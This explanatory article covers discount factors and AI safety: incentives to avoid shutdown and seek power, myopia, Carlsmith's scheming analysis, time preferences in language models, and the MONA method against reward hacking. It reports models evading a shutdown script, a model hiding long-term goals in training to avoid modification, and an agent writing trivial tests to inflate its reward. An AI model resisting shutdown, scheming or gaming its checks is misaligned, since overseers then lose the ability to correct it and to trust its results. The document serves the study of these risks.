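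Ayoub and colleagues address the problem by applying their theorem to the model as they test it, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. With a limited vocabulary and response length, there are only finitely many greedy policies, so a critical γ exists for them. But training adjusts the random version of the policy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best random policy will also be the best when decoded greedily. It also doesn't cover a deployed model that chooses its tokens partly at random.

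## How does the discount factor affect incentives to gain power or avoid shutdown?

An agent that expects to earn more by running than by being off has a reason to avoid shutdown, and γ determines how much it will give up to do so. Suppose the agent earns r per step while it runs and nothing once it is off. Its operator will switch it off after the current step unless the agent pays a cost c now to prevent this. If it accepts shutdown, its return is r. If it pays, its return is

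r − c + γr + γ²r + … = r − c + rγ/(1−γ).

The agent does better by giving up c whenever c is below rγ/(1−γ). Since γ/(1−γ) equals 1/(1−γ) − 1, this limit is the reward from one step fewer than the agent's nominal horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps.

Tampering may instead take time. Suppose the shutdown is due in m steps and disabling the switch takes all m of them. Complying gives the agent a reward of r per step for m steps and then nothing, while tampering gives it nothing for m steps and then r per step forever. Tampering is worth more when γ^m exceeds 1/2, that is, when m is shorter than the agent's half-life.

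| γ | Largest cost worth paying | Most steps worth spending on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9r | 6 |
| 0.99 | 99r | 68 |
| 0.999 | 999r | 692 |

A low γ weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown most when the shutdown is far away. If the shutdown is due in 100 steps, preventing it is worth 37r to an agent with γ = 0.99 and about 0.0003r to one with γ = 0.9. But the second agent's incentive grows as the shutdown approaches, and one step before it, preventing it is worth 9r to that agent.

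The direction of the incentive depends on r, how much more running is worth to the agent than being off. If r is negative, the agent will give up reward to be switched off, and it will give up more if γ is high.

### How many goals favor staying on?

The calculation assumed that running pays better than being off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study how often this is true across possible reward functions. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a given reward function R, the optimal value V*(s) measures how well an agent in state s could do, so they average it over a distribution of reward functions:

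POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

In their model, the agent receives R(s) for being in state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into a weighted average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that leads only to itself has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can move from a state to either of two others and stay there, that state has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of the two rewards. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with a higher POWER on average.

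They then use a symmetry argument to determine which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of every option on the left. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies makes right strictly better. Swapping again restores the original, so each reward function that favors left has its own counterpart that favors right. Therefore, among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favor right as left.

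This result holds for every γ, but few environments meet its condition, because the copies must match the originals step by step. When the agent maximizes average reward, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1, only the long-run behavior has to match. A shutdown state allows only one long-run behavior. The rest of the environment usually allows many, and most reward functions then make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In their example, a version of the video game Pac-Man with arbitrary rewards, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run behaviors.

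A small example shows what happens between γ = 0 and γ = 1. An agent can switch itself off or walk down a corridor to one of several rooms and stay there. Every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, including the off state and each step of the corridor. With n rooms and a corridor of k steps, the probability that switching off is optimal is

1/2 − γ^k · (n/(n+1) − 1/2).

| γ | 3 rooms, 1-step corridor | 99 rooms, 1-step corridor | 99 rooms, 50-step corridor |
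|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 5.9% | 49.7% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 1.5% | 20.4% |
| 0.999 | 25.0% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the two states it could enter next, so the number of rooms is irrelevant. A γ of 0.9 produces a strong tendency to stay on when the rooms are one step away, but almost none when they are 50 steps away. The strength of this tendency depends on how γ compares with the distance to the options that shutdown would remove.

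The theorem about average reward doesn't automatically apply to a γ slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks power at γ = 1 also does so just below it. They leave the matching claim about optimal behavior to future work. For a single reward function in a finite process, the critical discount factor described earlier gives a partial answer. At any γ above it, every optimal policy also has the highest average reward, so if every policy with the highest average reward avoids shutdown, every optimal policy at that γ does too. But the critical discount factor depends on the rewards and can be extremely close to 1.

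### The same action at different discount factors

Whether an action seeks power can depend on γ. Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that at γ = 0, a state's POWER depends on how many states the agent can reach in one step, at least when actions have predictable results and rewards are independent. Near γ = 1, it depends on where the agent can end up in the long run.

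Suppose one action leads to a junction with three exits that all lead to the same final state. Another leads to a junction with two exits, and the agent can stay at either forever. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the three-exit junction has a POWER of 0.75 − 0.25γ, because the agent can choose the best of three rewards once and has no choice after that. The two-exit junction has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The action leading to three exits therefore gives the agent more POWER when γ is below 1/3, and the other action does when γ is above 1/3.

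Turner suggests that greedier agents might tend to gather short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal ones gather long-term power. If so, lowering γ would change the kind of power an agent seeks without removing the incentive to seek it. At γ = 1, an agent's POWER already reflects everything it could later reach, so the agent can't expect any action to increase it, and seeking power means losing as few options as possible.

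An action that leads to more power also isn't always more likely to be optimal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, two actions lead to states with POWER 3/4 and 2/3 at γ = 1, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. The thesis adds a case at γ = 0.12 in which optimal paths go to the less powerful state with probability about 0.91.

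### Patience and the shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences instead of a distribution over reward functions. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

The First Theorem gives six conditions under which an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. The Second Theorem implies that an agent with complete and transitive preferences will rarely be indifferent to whether the button is pressed. For example, if an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a run of a given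 length, it can be indifferent between the short run and the long run in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs.

The Third Theorem concerns patience. Thornley represents how well the agent does at each step by a number, its utility. An agent is patient, in a given case, if it will give up some utility at an earlier step for a larger amount later. The theorem assumes that:

- preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available
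- the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utilities at each step and the same shutdown time
- the agent can compare any two options
- preferences are transitive.

The theorem shows that for every case in which such an agent is patient, there is a matching case in which it will accept lower utility at an earlier step to prevent or cause shutdown at a later step. More patient agents will accept larger losses of utility.

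Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. The argument has three steps:

1. The agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1.
2. It gains nothing from an extra step in which it discovers no facts. Discovering 50 facts and then shutting down is therefore as good as discovering 50, then none, and then shutting down.
3. By transitivity, it prefers discovering nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 facts and shutting down at once.

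The agent would therefore give up 50 facts to delay shutdown by one step. If it discounts geometrically and its utility is the number of facts, the first step of the argument requires 101γ to be greater than 50, which holds for any γ above 0.495. The later a gain comes, the larger it must be to outweigh the same loss. At γ = 0.9, a gain 100 steps away must be more than about 38,000 times the loss.

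The Third Theorem covers an agent's preferences between outcomes. To act on them, the agent also needs a way to affect the button, and it must value the outcome more than it dislikes using that method. Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but argues that nobody could currently be confident that the aversion was general and strong enough. For example, an agent trained not to block the button might still persuade its operator not to press it.

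### From optimal policies to trained agents

These theorems describe idealized agents. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents in many real tasks can observe only part of the situation, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their claim about "most" reward functions also gives equal weight to every way of reassigning rewards to states. Designers don't choose reward functions at random, although the researchers reply that it may still be hard to specify one without harmful incentives. Turner's thesis extends the results to many decision-making procedures that aren't optimal, so the assumption of optimality matters less. But this extension doesn't show that the goals agents acquire in practice resemble a random selection.

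Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to connect the theory to training. Thorstad (2026) restates their argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The argument assumes that an agent has learned a reward function that produces optimal behavior in the states it visited during training. Many reward functions do this but differ in other states, and the argument assumes they are all equally likely. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or continue to other unfamiliar states, including one it can keep returning to.

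For any learned reward function that makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown suboptimal if γ is high enough. For example, suppose being off gives a reward of 1 per step, while continuing means passing through a state with reward −5 and then staying in one with reward 0. Shutdown is optimal at every γ. After the 1 and the 0 are swapped, continuing is worth −5 + γ/(1−γ) and shutdown is worth 0, so continuing is better when γ is above 5/6. Below that value, the initial −5 still outweighs the discounted later reward.

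The equal-likelihood assumption means that the agent is as likely to have learned the second reward function as the first. Each additional state that the agent can keep returning to adds another reward function that favors continuing, which lowers the chance of shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the reward functions are equally likely because it implies that training has no influence on behavior in new states. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need separate training to leave an unattended albino snake alone, and Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features that carry over to new situations. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't establish that agents will learn the right lesson about shutdown. Thorstad accepts that training agents on more shutdown requests could improve safety.

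Experiments with language models suggest that factors other than γ can have a large effect on whether a model resists shutdown. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 percent. In a separate study of three leading models, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) eliminated resistance by explaining exactly how to comply.

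A change in γ can't explain these drops, because training had already ended and only the instructions changed. Some of the resistance probably came from confusion about which instruction to follow. The test also involved no serious harm and little opportunity for long-term gain, so it provides little evidence about whether a model that cared more about the distant future would resist more strongly.

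### A low discount factor as a safety measure

Impatience would weaken the incentives in these theorems. Thornley considers it promising to train impatient agents with time-discounted rewards, but warns that any degree of impatience will make an agent either less useful or less willing to be shut down. (Such training may not produce an impatient agent.) An agent with no patience at all would be of little use, because it would care only about the current step, which may last only as long as a single action. Thornley writes that it would seem to people to be "flailing wildly".

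A discount factor low enough to deter the tampering in the earlier example can also deter useful investment. Suppose an agent that earns r per step can stop earning for m steps to build a tool that doubles its income from then on. Building the tool is worthwhile when 2γ^m is greater than 1, which means m is shorter than the half-life. The agent would spend m steps disabling its off switch under exactly the same condition. With γ = 0.9, it won't spend seven steps on either.

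An engineer can therefore prevent tampering without losing useful investments of this kind only if tampering takes longer than those investments. Thornley's key question is whether people can ensure that manipulating the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. If tampering means giving up the equivalent of 50 steps of reward, the agent in the opening calculation won't do it when γ is below about 0.98. But that protection disappears if the agent finds a way to tamper that gives up less reward.

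A low γ also doesn't protect against large gains that come quickly. At γ = 0.1, a reward of 1,000 on the next step is worth 100 now. Capping rewards would help. If no reward can exceed r_max, all rewards after the current step are together worth at most about 0.11r_max at this γ. But even an agent with γ = 0 will take control of something if doing so maximizes its immediate reward.

The most serious drawback of a low γ may be that the agent also ignores delayed harm. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and that many agents would then prefer to be off. But this only applies to agents that care about the consequences, which may take time to arrive, so a low γ could remove this reason to accept shutdown.

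Suppose that, after receiving such a request, an agent expects to earn 1 per step by continuing. It also believes there is a 10 percent chance that, from 50 steps away, its work will start to cause lasting harm that counts as −20 per step. The expected harm is therefore 2 per step from then on, and continuing is worth

γ/(1−γ) − 2γ⁵⁰/(1−γ).

| γ | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
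| 0.9 | 8.9 | continue |
| 0.99 | −22 | shut down |
| 0.999 | −903 | shut down |

The agent prefers shutdown only if γ is above about 0.986. Here impatience makes it less willing to shut down, the opposite of its effect in the opening calculation. Patience has this benefit only if the agent's objective counts the harm. Otherwise, a high γ only strengthens the agent's incentive to continue.

Thornley also suggests dropping the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others (2026) tried this by training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents could extend a run in a small grid world by pressing a button. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose nearly at random between the available lengths, and they collected close to the maximum number of coins for whichever length they chose.

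Such an agent can be patient within a run of a given length without having a reason to prolong it. Thorstad objects that the loss of performance can be arbitrarily large. The agent picks a two-step run half the time even if a five-step run would collect many more coins. But this loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, while a low γ makes it worse at any task whose rewards come late.

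## Does a short-sighted training objective produce a short-sighted agent?

A low γ in training favors short-sighted behavior, but it doesn't determine what the trained agent will pursue. Suppose that in every training situation, the action with the highest immediate reward also leads to the most reward in the long run. An agent that maximizes immediate reward and an agent that maximizes reward over its whole life will then act identically and get equal scores. They may behave very differently in situations where those goals require different actions.

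### Three things called myopia

The word "myopia" covers three different things in this debate:

- a discount factor of 0, so that the objective counts only the current step's reward
- an objective that stops at the end of the episode, even if it counts every reward before that in full
- a trained agent that in fact cares only about the near term.

An engineer chooses the discount factor and the episode boundary, but whether the agent is myopic depends on what training produces. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on AI alignment, makes this distinction between "myopic training" and "myopic cognition". According to the essay, myopic training might lead to myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and the precise meaning of myopic cognition is still unclear.

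### Boundaries and discounts

Suppose episodes last 100 steps and γ = 0.99. From the first step, the last reward of the episode has a weight of 0.37. The discount alone would give a reward one step later almost the same weight, but the episode boundary sets that weight to 0. The boundary also gets closer with each step, while the discount's horizon stays the same length. On the final step only one reward is left, so the objective is as short-sighted as if γ were 0.

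Training algorithms usually apply γ only within an episode and leave out the next episode's rewards entirely. An agent could learn the discounting without learning to ignore rewards after the episode ends, especially if its actions in one episode affect the next. With γ = 0.99, such an agent would place 37 percent of its total weight on rewards after the end of a 100-step episode when the episode starts, and 99 percent on the final step. With γ = 0, the same mistake would be harmless because the agent would give no weight to future rewards.

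*Partial Agency*, another alignment essay, treats discounting as a "soft" episode boundary because sufficiently distant rewards matter so little that they might as well belong to a different episode. But a discounting agent still takes a distant reward into account if it is large or lasting, while a real boundary excludes every reward beyond it.

In many training setups, nothing that happens in one episode affects another. An agent in such a setup loses no reward by ignoring later episodes, so its behavior doesn't show whether it cares about them. A fully myopic agent passes up gains in later episodes even when it could get them.

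### Why training tends to favor the short term

*Partial Agency* gives an informal argument that ordinary training discourages sacrifices for later gain. Suppose a neural network answers a series of questions, and a slightly worse answer to one would make the next much easier. After each answer, training adjusts the network to make good answers more likely.

1. The adjustment after the worse answer weakens whatever part of the network caused it.
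2. The adjustment after the easy question strengthens whatever part answered it well, which need not be the part that made it easy.
3. Other parts of the network can exploit easy questions without paying for them, so they tend to win out.

The strategy can survive if the same part of the network both makes the sacrifice and receives the gain, but the essay describes this as fragile. The argument applies to learning from separate predictions, whereas reinforcement learning with γ above 0 credits actions with later rewards by design.

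### An agent that plays against its past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learners with γ = 0 ignore the future. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its own previous action serves as the opponent's move.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
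| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains 1/2 immediately but loses 1 on the next step, so cooperating is better only when γ is above 1/2, and an agent with γ = 0 should defect. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −1/2.

Agents that learned by REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of population-based training, which trains 10, 100 or 1,000 agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranks the agents only by their reward on the last step of the interval, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of agents from the best 20 percent, and randomly changes the learning rates. The rewards and the γ of 0 stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals the agents often learned to cooperate.

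The outer loop favors cooperation because it compares whole agents. If an agent cooperates with probability c at every step, its expected reward per step is (c − 1)/2, which rises with c. REINFORCE compares actions within a single step, where defecting is always better by 1/2. A habitual cooperator gives up that 1/2 whenever it cooperates, but it usually benefits from its own earlier cooperation.

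This explains why cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. In a control experiment where the outer loop instead adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. An outer loop can therefore favor later reward either by adding up rewards over a longer period or by selecting agents whose present reward reflects their past behavior.

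### Cooperation by mistake

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop. They used Q-learning with γ = 0, which here keeps an average of the immediate reward for each action. The agent chooses at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher average.

If both previous actions were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But the agent mostly repeats its previous action, so it usually defects right after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperates right after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Cooperating can therefore look about as good as defecting.

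In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and its averages for cooperating and defecting were both near −0.07. In other runs it settled on defecting, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. It required a special start, with an artificial memory of one defection after another and a first state set to "cooperated". Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

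This agent doesn't value later reward. It treats what usually accompanies its action as something the action causes, which makes its choices look patient. An observer who saw only those choices might conclude that its γ was above 1/2.

### Does the result carry over?

The same researchers built a toy news service with a recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article increases the user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. The recommender learns only from each prediction, so its objective does not account for later users. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent. Some change is inevitable in this simulation, so the relevant finding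 is that population-based training increased it.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another agent gets the benefit of its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near its original level, although cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent with 10 agents and one-step intervals. Context swapping didn't work for the recommender.

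An engineer who trains several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best monthly results also runs an outer loop. Choosing among a handful of versions is much weaker selection than replacing agents in a population of 1,000, so the effect is probably smaller. Still, setting γ to 0 and then picking the version with the best long-run results partly undoes the setting.

### Near-term motives for far-sighted actions

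*Open Problems with Myopia* describes ways an agent that cares only about the present might still act as if it cared about the future. In one example, pressing a button gives the agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, so a myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, making its total reward for this episode 1 − 10 = −9, whereas if it refuses, its predecessor probably also refused, and the total is 0. An agent that accepts this reasoning refuses to press.

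Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose the −10 instead falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. It should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past step 1,000.

Policy gradient training discourages both kinds of reasoning, because it penalizes each refusal for giving up a reward of 1 in the current episode. This pressure ends with training, so nothing would correct an agent that began to reason this way after deployment. But the agent would have to be able to think about its own copies, which the agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiments could not do.

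### Which episode does training reward?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this question in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. A system has a reason to do this only if it cares about what happens after the episode, so it matters where the episode ends.

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this period can't exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after July 1, and it may be much shorter. The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

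A short-sighted training objective may not produce a short-sighted agent. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take +1 for itself each day or give +10 to the next day's agent. If the developers call each day an episode, they may assume that training will teach the agent to take the +1. Judging by the REINFORCE results, a simple policy-gradient method would. Population-based training might not, in which case the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

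A language model reuses its computation at one token when it predicts later ones, and training adjusts that computation to help with those later predictions too. The objective is therefore less short-sighted than γ = 0, even though a developer might call the prediction of one token an episode. Carlsmith concludes that developers need to examine the details of the training process, and ideally run experiments, before assuming that the two kinds of episode match.

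### Goals that outlast the episode

Even if the developers identify the incentivized episode correctly, the model's goals may extend beyond it. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The goals "get as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "get as many coins as possible, ever" may earn the same reward, so training could produce either one.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect the longer one:

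- Goals don't naturally come with time limits. A model that learns to solve the math problem in front of it may still care whether the problem gets solved after its five minutes are up.
- A model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps. A limit in these units can correspond to almost any length of calendar time once the model acts in the real world.
- A model may start with a jumble of habits and impulses, then reflect on them and decide that what it really wants is coins over all time.

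Evolution is a loose precedent for a short-sighted process producing agents with long-term goals. It has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the future on that scale. Carlsmith warns against relying on the comparison, since many people who reflect on their goals still choose short-term ones.

The main argument for expecting a short-sighted agent is that training never directly rewards concern for what happens after the episode and penalizes that concern whenever it lowers reward. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century would get a low score. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, then penalizing it for waiting.

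How well this works depends on whether the model knows it is in training. If it doesn't, its choice shows which coins it wants, but if it does, it might take the coins now to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue coins later. The test would then reward the long-term goal it was supposed to remove.

Carlsmith also considers whether training might lengthen the horizon of a model's goals because a model with long-term goals would try harder to score well. Gradient descent makes tiny changes that each have to improve the score, and a slightly longer horizon may not help. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the brain connections of someone who mostly wants to spend the near future with family in order to make them devoted to the distant future. But such intuitions are unreliable in systems with so many parameters, and Carlsmith doesn't rule the possibility out.

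These arguments are mostly conceptual. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable parameter, so they couldn't have held a goal of either kind, and their behavior provides little evidence about the dispute. The case against long-term goals seems convincing only where training includes many conflicts between reward now and gains later. A low γ strengthens this case because training then also penalizes sacrifices within an episode, but only if the agent has chances to make such sacrifices. The answer matters for safety because long-term goals can give a system more reason to seek power.

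### A high discount factor can produce a short-sighted agent

A far-sighted training objective can also produce a short-sighted agent. If an agent is trained with γ = 0.999 in an environment that rewards every good action immediately, it has no need to learn to wait. It may learn to take the nearest reward, which is optimal there, and keep doing so where waiting would earn more reward.

Delayed benefits are also hard to detect, because a high γ makes the return noisier. At γ = 0.999, a benefit of 1 that arrives 500 steps after an action has a weight of 0.61. If each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, an agent that averages returns must try the action more than 5,000 times before this benefit exceeds two standard errors. If training ends sooner, the agent may ignore the benefit despite its substantial weight in the objective.

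### Time preferences in language models

The γ used in training may reveal little about a system's attitude to time, as language models show. They are usually trained with a γ of 1, but it applies to tokens within a response, not to months or years. They have also learned from a vast amount of text by people, who do discount the future.

To measure a model's time preference, researchers usually ask it to choose between amounts of money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or various sums after delays of 1 to 60 months. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fit a hyperbolic curve closely and a geometric one poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. The main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so its results make models in general look more consistent than they are.

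Hyperbolic discounting doesn't by itself imply that an agent places considerable weight on the future, although *Utility Engineering* draws that conclusion about larger models. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 1.6 percent, while a geometric discounter with γ = 0.98 per month gives it 30 percent.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire designed for people to estimate models' discount rates. The rates were three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013 per day. A sum loses half its value after about 77 days at the human rate and after roughly 230 to 615 days at the models' rates.

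These preferences were not stable. Asking for written reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. In a second test, the smaller model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model picked the larger sum 47 to 53 percent of the time. Its answers depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases.

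Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted the 4-billion-parameter model's preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. They did not retrain the model, so no discount factor changed.

Other studies find similar instability. A consistent discounter should become more willing to wait as the later payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. The fitted choices of most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) didn't follow this pattern. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that some reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A single discount rate estimated for a model may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

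### What stated choices can show

A language model that picks $1,000 now over $1,500 next year receives neither amount, so its answer is a stated preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that stated preferences often diverge from behavior in both language models and people. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) predicts such a gap because models learn from human text, which contains the same inconsistencies.

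A better test has the model perform the task it chooses, as 20 models did in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. It isn't evidence of impatience, because the models never had to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. A similar design could test patience by letting an agent give up early progress in a long task for greater progress later.

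Stated choices are still useful evidence when a model's job is to give advice. If a client asks whether to take a pension as a lump sum or as monthly payments, the model's answer may affect the client's finances for decades, so inconsistent discounting is a practical defect whether or not the model has preferences of its own. But the answer gives little indication of whether the model, working as an agent, would sacrifice success on its current task for a gain after the task ends.

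## Can a short-sighted objective train an agent that is useful over long tasks?

With γ = 0, an agent gets no credit during training for preparatory work, because the benefits come only at later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which keeps γ at 0 but includes in each action's reward an overseer's forecast of how useful that action will be for the rest of the task. The method is meant to keep the agent from learning harmful long-term strategies, even ones the overseer wouldn't recognize as harmful.

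### The two objectives

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent maximizes when it takes action a in state s | r(s, a) + E[γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] | r(s, a) + A(s, a) |
| Where the foresight comes from | the rewards that follow the action | the overseer's forecast |

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and A(s, a) is the approval reward. In the earlier two-choice example, an agent with γ = 0 takes the +1 on the left. If the overseer foresees the +2 on the right and gives an approval reward of 2 for going right and 0 for going left, the agent goes right, even though its objective still covers only one step.

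A MONA agent acts optimally if the approval A(s, a) equals γ times the expected value of the next state under the best policy, because r(s, a) + A(s, a) is then the quantity that the best policy maximizes in the Bellman equation. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval comes from the values of an imperfect expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state.

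The agent can do better than the expert because judging an action is often easier than thinking of it. Suppose the expert in the two-choice example always goes left, which is worth 2.44 at γ = 0.9. The expert can work out that going right once and then left forever is worth 2.75. An agent that takes the action the expert approves of goes right every time, which is worth 3.20.

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. In the language-model experiments, a step is one whole response from the model, up to 4,096 tokens long, so the objective is short-sighted between the model's responses but not within them.

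### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two forms:

- In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes an undesired action that itself receives a high reward. An example is a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear.
- In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient for that return. An example is disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught.

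MONA targets the multi-step form. Ordinary training can reinforce disabling the sensor because it leads to reward later. With γ = 0, that later reward does not reinforce the earlier action.

A theorem makes this precise using the idea of a control incentive. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity. In a diagram of causes and effects, this requires a path from the agent's action through the quantity to something the agent's objective counts. Let s_i be the state that results from action a_i, and let T be the last step. The theorem covers both methods:

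- Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive on all the states s_i, …, s_T and all the rewards r_i, …, r_T.
- Under MONA, it has a control incentive on s_i, its immediate reward and its approval reward, but not on s_(i+1), …, s_T or r_(i+1), …, r_T.

The proof traces how action a_i affects s_i, which affects s_(i+1), and so on to every later reward. Under MONA, the objective for a_i doesn't count those later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to influence them through a_i.

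The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also concerns only what training rewards, so the trained model may still have long-term goals.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solves Python programming problems in two steps. It writes ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then writes code that should pass them. This setup represents an overseer who relies partly on the agent to evaluate its own work.

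The two steps have separate rewards:

- For the tests, another copy of the model gives each test 1 point if its input is valid and its output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. The reward is mainly the average score, with small adjustments for format and the number of tests, and it has a tenth of the weight of the code reward.
- For the code, the reward is the fraction of the agent's own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

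The grader isn't instructed to check whether the tests cover the problem well. To measure true performance, the researchers ran the code on separate high-quality tests. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

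Both methods used the same rewards. Ordinary training adjusted the test-writing step using the rewards from both steps, while MONA adjusted it using only the test reward, which served as a rough form of approval.

The ordinary agent got a higher measured reward, but the MONA agent's code did better on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On one sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

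The weights help explain the difference. Returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which raises the reward by 0.016. If the grader lowers the average test score from 1 to 0.9 because the tests are repetitive, this reduces the weighted reward by only 0.01, so the hack still increases the total. Under MONA, the gain from shorter code doesn't count toward the test-writing step, so training favors the better tests.

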